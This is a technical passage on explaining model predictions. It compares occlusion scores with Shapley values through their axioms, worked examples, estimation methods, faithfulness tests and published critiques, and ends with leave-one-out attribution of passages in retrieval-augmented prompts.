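Game theorists justify the Shapley value by a list of conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a common list of four. In the notation used here, with linearity in place of their closely related additivity axiom, the list is:

| Axiom | Requirement | Does occlusion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the total effect. | No |
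| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, the two variables have equal scores. | Yes |
| Dummy | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S that does not contain i, then i scores zero. | Yes |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. | Yes |

Shapley's own list has only three axioms, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, because one of them covers both efficiency and dummy players.

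Occlusion satisfies symmetry, the dummy property and linearity, but not efficiency. If i and j meet the condition for symmetry, it applies when S contains every variable except those two. Then v(N without j) = v(N without i), so a_i = a_j. If i is a dummy, taking S to be every other variable gives v(N) = v(N without i), so a_i = 0. Linearity holds because an occlusion score is a difference between two outputs. Efficiency fails for the product model x1x2, since its scores add up to 2 and its total effect is 1.

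The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to variables that never matter, but a variable with a score of zero may still matter. Under occlusion, for example, both variables in the OR model score zero. The Shapley value can also give zero to variables that matter. In the product model at (1, 1), with replacement values of −1 for both variables, the total effect is zero, so by symmetry both Shapley values are zero, although replacing either variable alone changes the output from 1 to −1.

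### Why the axioms lead to equal shares

One of the switches described earlier illustrates what the axioms require. It is a function that adds c to the output only when every variable in a group T is present.

Variables outside T never change this function, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. For any two variables i and j in T and any set S that contains neither, adding either one to S leaves the output at zero because the other is still missing. By symmetry, all members of T therefore have the same score. By efficiency, the scores add up to c, so each member of T receives c/|T|.

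Any v is a sum of such switches plus a constant, which contributes nothing to any score. By linearity, a variable's score is therefore the sum of its scores for the separate switches, which is Σ d(S)/|S| over the groups S that contain it. This formula is the only rule based on v that can satisfy all four axioms, and it does. For example, the shares of each d(S) add up to d(S), so the scores add up to the total effect.

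Without efficiency, the argument still implies that every member of T gets the same score, but it doesn't determine how large that score is. Under occlusion, each member's score is c.

Symmetry is needed as well. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a rule that uses a single fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. For x1x2x3, when every input equals 1 and the replacement values being averaged over are almost always 0, this rule gives nearly everything to the variable that arrives last, whereas the Shapley value gives each variable a third. The rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, and Sundararajan and Najmi use it to refute an earlier claim that symmetry follows from the other conditions.

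Deep SHAP is a method for neural networks that applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. If a network multiplies x1 by x2 and then multiplies the result by x3, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x3 and 1/4 each to x1 and x2. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x1 and 1/4 each to x2 and x3. The two networks compute the same function, so the difference comes only from how they are built.

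### Starting from the interactions

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) reached the Shapley value from the opposite direction. They started with the output on each subset of variables, averaged over the possible values of the missing ones. They defined the interactions as the amounts that add up to these outputs, so these interactions are the joint effects d(S). They then divided each interaction equally among its variables, reasoning that all of them are equally responsible because the interaction would not exist if any one of them were missing.

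Occlusion relies on the same fact to credit each member with the full amount, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude from it that the members have equal claims to a single amount. Their interpretation is disputed, but the arithmetic that follows from it is settled.

They prove that the equal shares are Shapley values by writing each d(S) in terms of model outputs and collecting the terms. If s variables other than i are present, and k = n − s − 1 are missing, the output with i present appears once for every larger group that could be formed from the missing variables, with alternating signs and divided by the size of the group. Its total weight is

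1/(s + 1) − k/(s + 2) + … ± 1/n = s! k! / n!,

which is the weight in Shapley's formula. For three variables and s = 0, the sum is 1 − 2/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. For s = 1 it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These match the weights used above for the book.

### The earlier examples again

Applying the same division to the earlier models gives the values in the table below. Every input is 1 unless the table gives another value, and every replacement is 0.

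| Model | Occlusion scores | Shapley values | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 + 2x2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x2 | 4, 3 | 3.5, 2.5 | 6 |
| 4x1 + 3x2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 7 |
| x1x2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 OR x2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 OR x2 OR x3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (0.8, 0.8) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| x1x2 + (x3 OR x4) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
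| x1 + x2, ignoring x3 and x4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

In the OR model, the Shapley value gives each variable its independent effect of 1 plus half of the joint effect of −1, for a total of 1/2. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's averaged version, each variable receives 1/8.

Occlusion and the Shapley value each give identical scores to some models that the other distinguishes. The second and third rows of the table have the same occlusion scores but different Shapley values, and so do the last two rows. The product and the OR have identical Shapley values, although removing one variable reduces the product's output to zero and leaves the OR's unchanged.

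The Shapley value's division of joint effects can change a ranking, as in the logical rule C = A1 and (A2 equals A3) with the same averaged replacements as before.

| Records (A1, A2, A3) | Occlusion scores | Shapley values | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 5/24, 5/24 | 3/4 |
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/3, −1/24, −1/24 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/6, 5/24, 5/24 | 1/4 |
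| (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1/6, 1/24, 1/24 | 1/4 |

For the record (1, 0, 0), occlusion ranks the three attributes equally, but the Shapley value ranks A1 first. A1's value is its full independent effect of 1/4 plus a third of the 1/4 that all three attributes produce together, so 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Both of A2's effects are shared with other attributes, so its value is 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24.

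For the record (0, 0, 0), the rule is false because A1 is 0. A2 and A3 match, which on its own makes "true" more likely, so they count slightly against the answer "false". Occlusion still gives both a score of zero, because the joint effect of all three attributes cancels the pair's negative effect.

The cancer patient's Shapley values cannot be calculated from her occlusion chart, because the chart has one number per variable and the calculation requires the separate joint effects. Her Shapley values would add up to at most 31.9 percentage points, compared with 108.4 for her occlusion scores.

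### Other ways to share a joint effect

A variable's share of a joint effect depends on the number of variables in the group, s. The table compares four methods for groups of two or more variables. Its last three columns give the total credit each method assigns, as a fraction of the joint effect.

| Method | Share of each variable | Sum of the shares | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
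| Occlusion | 1 | s | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 1/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(s−1) | s/2^(s−1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Adding a variable alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. Like the Shapley value, it averages the change in output when a variable joins each subset of the others, but it gives all 2^(n−1) subsets the same weight. A variable brings in a joint effect of s variables only if the other s − 1 are already present. Each of them is in half of the subsets, so all of them are present in 1/2^(s−1) of the subsets. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) prove this formula and the corresponding one for the Shapley value in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*.

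The Shapley and Banzhaf values divide a pair's joint effect the same way, but for any larger group the Banzhaf value credits less than the full joint effect. In the study room, it gives the book 3.5 and the other objects 0.5 each, for a sum of 4.5 instead of 5. In a group of ten, it leaves about 98% of the joint effect uncredited.

Zheng and colleagues also describe models in a second way, which allows for OR effects. An OR effect contributes to the output whenever at least one variable in a group is present. In this description, the only effect in the model x1 OR x2 is an OR effect of 1. Dividing it equally gives each variable 1/2, so the Shapley value is the same in both descriptions.

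Integrated Gradients also shares out each joint effect exactly once, but the shares need not be equal. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values and adds up how much of the change in output comes from each variable's slope. It therefore needs a model with usable slopes, which excludes decision trees. Deng and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients divides each term of the Taylor series in proportion to the variables' powers. Two thirds of a term in x1²x2 goes to x1 and one third to x2, while the Shapley value gives each half.

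Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on f = (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), replacing removed inputs with zero. The output is 216. x1 alone gives 125 and x2 alone gives 1, so the joint effect is 90.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 215 | 91 | 306 |
| Shapley value | 170 | 46 | 216 |
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 |

The joint effect is the sum of two terms. Integrated Gradients divides the 75 from 3x1²x2 by giving 50 to x1 and 25 to x2, and the 15 from 3x1x2² by giving 5 to x1 and 10 to x2. Its total scores for x1 and x2 have the same ratio as the inputs, 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find this result a little more principled, but point out that the method depends on inputs partway between the baseline and the original. For a photograph with a black baseline, these are darker copies of the picture, whereas the Shapley value uses mixtures of original and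 black pixels.

Integrated Gradients satisfies efficiency, the dummy axiom, linearity and a version of symmetry stated for the model f. The uniqueness proof still holds because it covers only rules that calculate their scores from v. At (1, 1) with zeros as replacements, x1x2 and x1²x2 have the same output for every selection of variables, so any such rule must give them the same scores. Integrated Gradients can give them different scores because it also evaluates the model at points between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

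### The axioms apply to v

Another limit is that the axioms determine a unique division only for a given v, which the analyst chooses by choosing the replacement values. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this choice makes the uniqueness result much less meaningful, since different versions of v lead to very different Shapley values for the same model and input.

The clearest case arises when the method infers missing values from the remaining ones. In the earlier example of f = x1 with two variables that always match, v rises from 1/2 to 1 at (1, 1) as soon as either variable is present, so each variable has a Shapley value of 1/4. x2 receives credit even though the model ignores it, because the dummy axiom applies to v, and v depends on x2. Occlusion gives both variables zero here, so neither method identifies x1 as the variable the model uses.

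Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a trained model. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten measurements. Shapley values based on inferred replacements also credited the other seven, while those based on a fixed baseline gave them zero. For the fixed baseline, they prove a uniqueness result that applies to the model itself, but it needs two further conditions. Changing a variable's units must not change its score, and raising a variable must not lower its score if the output never falls as that variable rises.

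### What the division costs

For n variables, occlusion takes n + 1 runs of the model, while the Shapley value takes 2^n because it requires the output for every subset of variables. For the six variables in the cancer patient's chart, 64 runs instead of seven is still manageable, but twenty variables require more than a million. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) compares estimation methods on a task with n = 50, where exact calculation would take about 10^15 evaluations, so it uses an estimate from 200,000 evaluations as its reference value.

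If no joint effect involves more than two variables, there is a shortcut. Occlusion then gives a variable its independent effect plus the whole of its pairs, and adding the variable alone gives only the independent effect. The Shapley value is exactly halfway between them:

φ_i = [a_i + d({i})] / 2.

This takes 2n + 2 runs, or 42 for twenty columns. The formula gives too much weight to the effects of larger groups. In the study room it gives 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6 instead of 5.

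Some models have a structure that makes exact calculation fast, such as linear models and, with the TreeSHAP algorithm, ensembles of decision trees. For other models, analysts estimate the Shapley value from a sample of subsets.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method follows directly from the definition by orders. To estimate the score of variable i, it draws a random order and a random record, then runs the model on two inputs. Both inputs have the original values for the variables before i and the random record's values for those after i. Variable i has its original value in one input and the random record's value in the other. The estimate is the difference between the two outputs, averaged over many draws. On average, this estimate equals the true Shapley value.

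For a model that returns probabilities, about 65,000 samples per variable are enough in the worst case to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. This number is the same however many variables there are, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of doubling with each new one. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the experiments, the samples varied much less than in the worst case, and about a thousand per variable gave a fairly small error. Most explanations took less than a minute on a 2 GHz laptop, but for one type of model, an explanation took more than an hour on a data set on irregular heartbeats with 279 variables.

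Most recent methods use each model run to improve the estimates for all the variables at once. They fit a simpler function to the sampled outputs and calculate the Shapley values of that function. Kernel SHAP, from 2017, fits a linear function, weighting the subsets so that its coefficients would be the exact Shapley values if the sample included every subset. Leverage SHAP, from 2025, samples the subsets more efficiently. Regression MSR, also from 2025, fits decision trees and then corrects for their errors.

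Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why these methods do better when they evaluate each subset S together with its complement, the set of all variables outside S. Every order has a reverse. If i arrives after the variables in S in one order, then in the reverse it arrives after all the variables that are neither i nor in S. Averaging the two changes in output leaves only differences between a subset and its complement:

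v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(N without S)] / 2.

The Shapley value depends on v_odd alone, so an estimator can ignore the rest of the model. The researchers' method, OddSHAP, fits only v_odd and includes the joint effects that appear largest. They tested eleven estimators on eight tasks, with roughly 100 model runs per variable. The table gives the mean squared errors of four estimators on three of the tasks. The units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

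| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 word tokens (1,440 runs) | Cancer data, 30 variables (2,281 runs) | Crime data, 101 variables (11,126 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of orders | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight tasks. A method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more variables did better than OddSHAP on most of the tree-based tasks where it could run. It did much worse on the neural networks, where such interactions mattered.

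Other recent methods use the results so far to choose which subsets to evaluate next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) does this with a statistical model of v that also estimates its own uncertainty, but a run of 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with the odd part of v and is between 233 and 1,634 times faster, with about the same accuracy overall. Across 14 tasks, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP with about half as many evaluations.

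Choosing the subsets still takes about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 evaluations on the larger tasks. Rundel and colleagues found that the extra time is worthwhile if one run of the model takes at least a tenth of a second. When a run takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. On a few tasks with at most 20 variables, simpler methods were more accurate than ShapleyOG, and the researchers do not know why.

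A faster method may also estimate something other than the Shapley value. The method in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains a model with 121 variables in minutes, while the best-scoring alternative takes hours. However, it gives the smallest and largest subsets more weight than the Shapley value does. It therefore divides joint effects differently, and its scores may not add up to the total effect, no matter how many samples the analyst draws.

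## Are equal shares more faithful than whole credit?

The extra computation behind Shapley values is worthwhile only if dividing the joint effects gives a better explanation. Researchers usually discuss this in terms of faithfulness, or how accurately the scores reflect what the model does. Deng and colleagues consider occlusion unfaithful because it credits each joint effect repeatedly. But every occlusion score is the exact effect of removing one variable, which is often not true of a Shapley value.

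### Three principles for fourteen methods

After proving how fourteen attribution methods treat each effect, Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging them:

1. Low approximation error: the effects that a method takes into account should add up to nearly the whole output.
2. No allocation to unrelated variables: an independent effect should go only to its own variable, and a joint effect only to members of its group.
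3. Complete allocation: the amounts credited for each effect should add up to exactly that effect.

In the study room, occlusion assigns a total credit of 6 for a joint effect of 2, which breaks the principle of complete allocation. The table gives the ratings for all fourteen methods. All except the Shapley value and the occlusion methods use gradients or pass scores backwards through a network's layers.

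| Methods | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Deep SHAP, two versions of DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single-variable occlusion, prediction difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patch occlusion | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient × Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Yes | No | Yes |

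Only the occlusion methods fail complete allocation. Patch occlusion is the only method that fails a second principle, because assigning a patch's score to its pixels credits some of them with effects they don't contribute to.

The three principles do not require equal shares, since a rule that gives x1 the whole joint effect of the product model and x2 nothing would satisfy them. The principles therefore support completeness, but a case for the Shapley value in particular also needs symmetry.

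The ratings also depend on how one describes a method. Gradient × Input multiplies each variable's slope by its value. In the product model f = x1x2 at (1, 1), both slopes are 1, so both scores are 1, as in occlusion. Yet Gradient × Input passes complete allocation and occlusion fails it. Deng and colleagues treat Gradient × Input as explaining a linear approximation to the model, and the method distributes all of that approximation among the variables. They therefore count its error under the first principle instead of the third.

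A more basic problem is that complete allocation treats each score as a share of something. If a score is meant to measure the effect of removing one variable, there is no reason for the scores to add up. Deng and colleagues write that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal, and that the right method depends on the task. For example, Integrated Gradients tends to give a larger part of a joint effect to pixels with larger values, such as white ones, so they suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better.

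### Two tests on trained networks

Deng and colleagues then checked whether methods that satisfy more principles also do better on two existing measures.

Infidelity measures how poorly the scores predict changes in the output, so lower is better. The analyst alters the input many times and averages the squared difference between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. Deng and colleagues measured infidelity by removing squares of pixels from MNIST digits, using two three-layer networks with sigmoid units, one of them convolutional. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

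The other measure, bounding-box accuracy, compares an attribution map with a box a person drew around the object in a photograph. If the box contains m pixels, the analyst takes the m highest-scoring pixels and calculates the fraction inside the box. Deng and colleagues used the classifiers VGG-16 and VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs whose boxes covered less than a third of the image. Methods that satisfied all three principles did "a bit better on average".

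Neither result isolates the effect of repeated crediting. Deng and colleagues plotted performance against the number of principles satisfied, which groups together methods with different faults. Among the methods that satisfy two principles, Gradient × Input leaves out effects, Deep Taylor credits unrelated variables, and single-variable occlusion credits joint effects repeatedly. Any of these faults could explain a worse average for the group.

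Bounding-box accuracy also depends only on the ranking of the pixels. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it cannot detect scores that add up to twice the total effect. Repeated crediting affects the result only where it changes which pixels rank highest. The measure assumes that the network relies on the object itself. Deng and colleagues point out that human intuition about where the object is may not match the network's logic, and a perfect explanation of a classifier that recognised boats by the water would score badly.

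### The choice of removals decides the winner

Infidelity is more relevant to the dispute because it uses the size of the scores, but its result depends heavily on what the analyst removes. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), prove that several well-known methods, including single-variable occlusion and the Shapley value, are each optimal for a different choice of alterations. As the alterations shrink towards zero, the best explanation approaches the gradient.

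The product model shows why. When removing variables changes them from 1 to 0, the predicted change in output is the sum of their scores. Removing x1 or x2 alone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The table gives the average squared error for four sets of scores.

| Scores of x1, x2 | Test removes one variable | Test removes both | Test uses all three removals equally |
|---|---|---|---|
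| 1, 1 (occlusion) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ½, ½ (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1, 0 (all credit to x1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| ⅔, ⅔ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Occlusion predicts the drop exactly when the test removes one variable at a time, and the Shapley value does so when the test removes both. Their errors are equal when the test removes both variables one fifth of the time. If the test uses all three possible removals equally often, giving each variable a score of ⅔ produces a smaller error than either method, although the scores then add up to 4/3 instead of 1. Each method's errors are the same size for the OR model, but occlusion predicts too small a drop instead of too large a one.

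So infidelity favours complete scores by construction only when the test removes everything at once. The only condition on the best scores is then that they add up to the total effect. The scores in the third row of the table are as complete as the Shapley values, but they do no better than occlusion on the mixed test.

The same reasoning covers a joint effect of any size. Suppose a group of s variables has a joint effect d, and the test removes m of them. The actual output loses d once. Adding up the occlusion scores predicts a loss of m × d, and adding up the Shapley values predicts (m/s) × d. The errors are therefore

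occlusion: (m − 1) × d, and Shapley value: (1 − m/s) × d, ignoring sign.

Occlusion is exact when m is 1, where the Shapley value predicts too little, but the Shapley value is always closer than occlusion when m is 2 or more. This comparison holds for a single joint effect, because the errors from several effects can cancel.

The squares that Deng and colleagues removed contain several neighbouring pixels, which a network is likely to use together to recognise a pen stroke. Their test therefore probably removed two or more members of many groups, which favours equal shares. If they had removed one pixel at a time, using occlusion's replacement values, occlusion would have had an infidelity of zero on every network. Both tests are valid, but the one with large squares measures how well the scores predict the effect of removing regions rather than single pixels.

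Patch occlusion is also at a disadvantage because it gives every pixel the score of its whole patch. If the test removes a nine-pixel patch, the prediction counts that score nine times, even in a model with no joint effects.

### What only a removal score gives

The effect of removing a variable and its share of a total are different quantities, so they can differ without either being wrong. In the product model, removing x1 lowers the output by 1, but its Shapley value is ½, the average of a change of 0 and a change of 1. No single removal or addition of x1 changes the output by ½. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes Shapley attribution as a kind of occlusion analysis that uses a much broader set of patterns. Using more patterns captures the joint effects of variables, but the resulting average no longer gives the outcome of any particular experiment.

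The difference matters when someone wants to act on one variable. The cancer patient's occlusion chart correctly implied that QCancer would return a risk of 1.1% for the same patient without difficulty swallowing. Her Shapley values would not allow that calculation, because subtracting the share for swallowing from 31.9% would give a number that QCancer would not normally return for any such patient.

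Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who introduced prediction difference in 2008, regarded its treatment of dependent attributes as a merit. In their rule C = A1 and (A2 equals A3), A2 is useless without A3, but the method gives both a nonzero score for the record (1, 0, 0). Crediting each member of the group in this way helps an analyst find everything the answer depends on. However, the method does not always find these attributes, because all the scores are zero for some other records under the same rule.

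A more reliable advantage of occlusion is that it never credits a variable the model ignores. Changing such a variable while the others keep their values cannot change the output, whether the replacement is fixed, drawn from the data or inferred from the other variables. The Shapley value can credit an ignored variable when the method infers missing values, as it did for the diabetes data.

Two articles on logical explanations raise a related objection to the Shapley value. Both start from minimal sets of input values that guarantee the model's answer, meaning that no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a variable as relevant if it appears in at least one such set. It proves that for Boolean functions with any number of variables, the Shapley value can rank an irrelevant variable above a relevant one. *The Inadequacy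 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already shown that a relevant variable can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

The 2008 rule contains a mild example. For the record (0, 0, 0), A1 = 0 is enough to make the rule false, and the values of A2 and A3 do not help guarantee that result. A2 and A3 are therefore irrelevant, but each has a Shapley value of −1/24 and an occlusion score of zero.

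For yes-or-no variables, a nonzero occlusion score proves that the variable is relevant. If changing only variable i changes the answer, then every set of values that guarantees the answer must include i. A variable with a score of zero may or may not be relevant. For the record (0, 0, 1), all three attributes score zero, yet all three are relevant, because A1 = 0 guarantees "false" on its own, and so does the mismatch between A2 and A3.

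A defender of the Shapley value could argue that feature values can influence a prediction without guaranteeing it. When A1 is unknown, a match between A2 and A3 makes "true" more likely, and the −1/24 reflects this. In v, this influence appears only when A1 is missing. Whether it belongs in an explanation of a record where A1 is known depends on whether the reader is asking about that record or about an average over less complete ones.

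### One number per variable

Some of the strongest objections apply to both methods, because both reduce all the effects involving a variable to one number. With three variables, an analyst could remove seven different combinations, and adding up three scores usually cannot predict all seven drops. Addition can predict them all only if the model has no joint effects.

Ancona and colleagues make the same point about occlusion and four gradient-based methods with their Sensitivity-n theorem. To measure the methods' error, they also drew 100 random sets of n variables for each input and calculated the correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the actual change in output. They averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs and repeated this for values of n from one up to about 80% of the variables. The models included digit classifiers, networks that classified small and large photographs,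 and two networks that classified film reviews.

Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n rose. On simple models, it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. On a shallow network for film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others, all the methods agreed and gave good predictions of the effect of removing sets of nearly every size.

Correlation ignores overall scale, so doubling every score would not change it. The decline therefore reflects errors that vary from one set to another and not just a sum that is too large. The experiments did not include the Shapley value, so they do not show how equal shares would have done. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important variables, and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that depend on many variables. They regard these as two different goals. That distinction is also the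 best reply to their theorem, because an analyst rarely needs one set of scores to predict removals of every size and can choose a method for the size that matters.

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a different problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They prove that when a method is both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, its scores can be no more useful than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

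An example with one variable shows the difficulty. Let f = x and g = 3x − 2x², with an input of 1 and a replacement of 0. Both models output 0 at the replacement and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. A user therefore can't infer from the positive score whether raising x would raise the output.

Occlusion has the same limitation. The theorems do not cover it as stated because it is not complete in general, but with only one variable it also gives x a score of 1 in both models. Comparing an input with a distant baseline provides little information about small changes near the input, however a method divides the joint effects.

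Contributions and slopes measure different things, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues imagine two investments that produce a future capital of 1.05x1 + 10x2, with $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2. The first investment contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000, but an extra dollar earns far more in the second. The contributions are correct, but an investor who used them to decide where to put the next dollar would choose badly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, an analyst who wants to know what happens at x = 1.1 can run the model there. Occlusion follows this advice for one task, predicting the effect of removing a single variable.

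The theorems also concern what can happen somewhere in a large class of models. If an analyst knows that the model's output never falls as x rises, g is ruled out, and a positive score for an increase in x does give the right direction in the example.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues criticize the Shapley value itself. They argue that applying it to models introduces mathematical properties that people would not expect from an explanation. They also compare Shapley-based explanations with established accounts of what people want from explanations, and find that the game being solved does not match how people use the answer. They advise against using these explanations except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation.

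One unexpected property is that a method that infers missing values can give credit to a variable the model ignores. An analyst can avoid this by using fixed replacements, though these can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. The mismatch with people's purposes is harder to answer in general. The Shapley value has a clear meaning in at least one narrow setting, where someone wants to divide the gap between a specific input and a specific baseline and accepts symmetry as a fair way to do it. The wine-labelling study, in which participants added up the signed bars, gives some support for this use. That setting doesn't include someone who wants to know what would happen without one variable.

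*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once when variables are strongly correlated. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of variables, and does not refer to the sum of the scores. Suppose two columns carry nearly the same information, and retraining produces equally accurate models that rely on one column or the other. A ranking that follows each model will change with retraining, while a fixed ranking will be wrong for some of the models. An analyst can avoid both problems by leaving the two columns tied, but the ranking is then incomplete. Switching from occlusion to the Shapley value does not remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from the choice between models, before any score is computed.

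### Three effects and three questions

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This goes a little too far once someone has specified what they want to know. If the question is how much the output of x1x2 falls without x1, the answer is 1, not ½.

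Fumagalli and colleagues organise the choice more usefully, by how much of the joint effects each measure includes. They call a variable's independent effect d({i}) the pure effect, its Shapley value the partial effect and its occlusion score the full effect.

The three differ for their test function F = 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, which ignores the fourth variable, at (1, 1, 1, 1) with zeros as replacements:

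| Effect | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Partial (Shapley value) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0 | 8 |
| Full (occlusion) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

A reader with only the middle row could divide the total effect of 8 among the variables, but could not tell that x1 and x3 contribute equally when alone, or that removing x1 would reduce the total by 4. Comparing the rows shows that the first three variables interact, and that x1 and x2 interact more than x3 does.

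The distinction is sharper when the variables are correlated and the method infers missing values from the remaining ones. At a correlation of 0.9, Fumagalli and colleagues found that all four variables, including the noise variable x4, had about equally high pure effects. An exact calculation gives about 6.4 for x4 and 6.5 for each of the others, out of a total effect of 7.1. Knowing x4 alone lets one guess the other three values fairly well, so x4 is informative about the output even though the model ignores it. Its full effect is zero because it adds nothing once the others are known. The pure effect is therefore useful for choosing one measurement to predict the output, but not for checking whether the model uses x4.

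In the review sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the Shapley value and occlusion score of "but" were both positive, although its pure effect was not. "Acting" had a negative pure effect, which may indicate a bias in the model, and its Shapley value was less negative.

Fumagalli and colleagues set out four questions to help analysts choose. The first two are whether to explain one prediction or the model's general behaviour, and whether to score single variables, groups or interactions. The other two are how far the replacements should reflect the data, and whether the scores should exclude joint effects, include them partially or include them fully. None of these questions has a universally right answer, and Fumagalli and colleagues do not claim that equal shares are the natural default.

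In a final experiment, the researchers trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, to predict house prices in California, and explained the variation in its predictions across all the houses instead of a single prediction. Latitude and longitude had large pure effects and a negative joint effect, which indicates that they partly duplicate each other. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, mostly through joint effects that involved location. An analyst who looked only at the pure effects could have discarded median income as unimportant, while the full effects alone would not have shown that its influence depended so heavily on location.

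## Where else does removing one thing at a time count joint effects repeatedly?

Occlusion scores can be computed for any set of things that can be present or absent, as long as each selection S of them has an output v(S). These things can be parts of one input to a fixed model, but they can also be passages in a chatbot's prompt, components inside the model, or columns in its training data. In all these cases, removing one thing at a time credits each joint effect to everything that takes part in it.

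### Passages in a prompt

Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they find relevant passages and add them to a language model's prompt before it answers. To find out which passages mattered, an analyst can delete one, run the model again and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. This is occlusion with passages as variables, though researchers usually call it leave-one-out. The deleted passage needs no replacement value, because the prompt can be shorter.

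Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, use the example of a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Answering it requires knowing that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. Suppose each fact is in a different passage, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares this case with one in which two passages are duplicates and either is enough.

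| Quantity | Both passages needed | Duplicate passages |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), no passages | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v({1}), v({2}), one passage | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| v({1, 2}), both passages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 1.6 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

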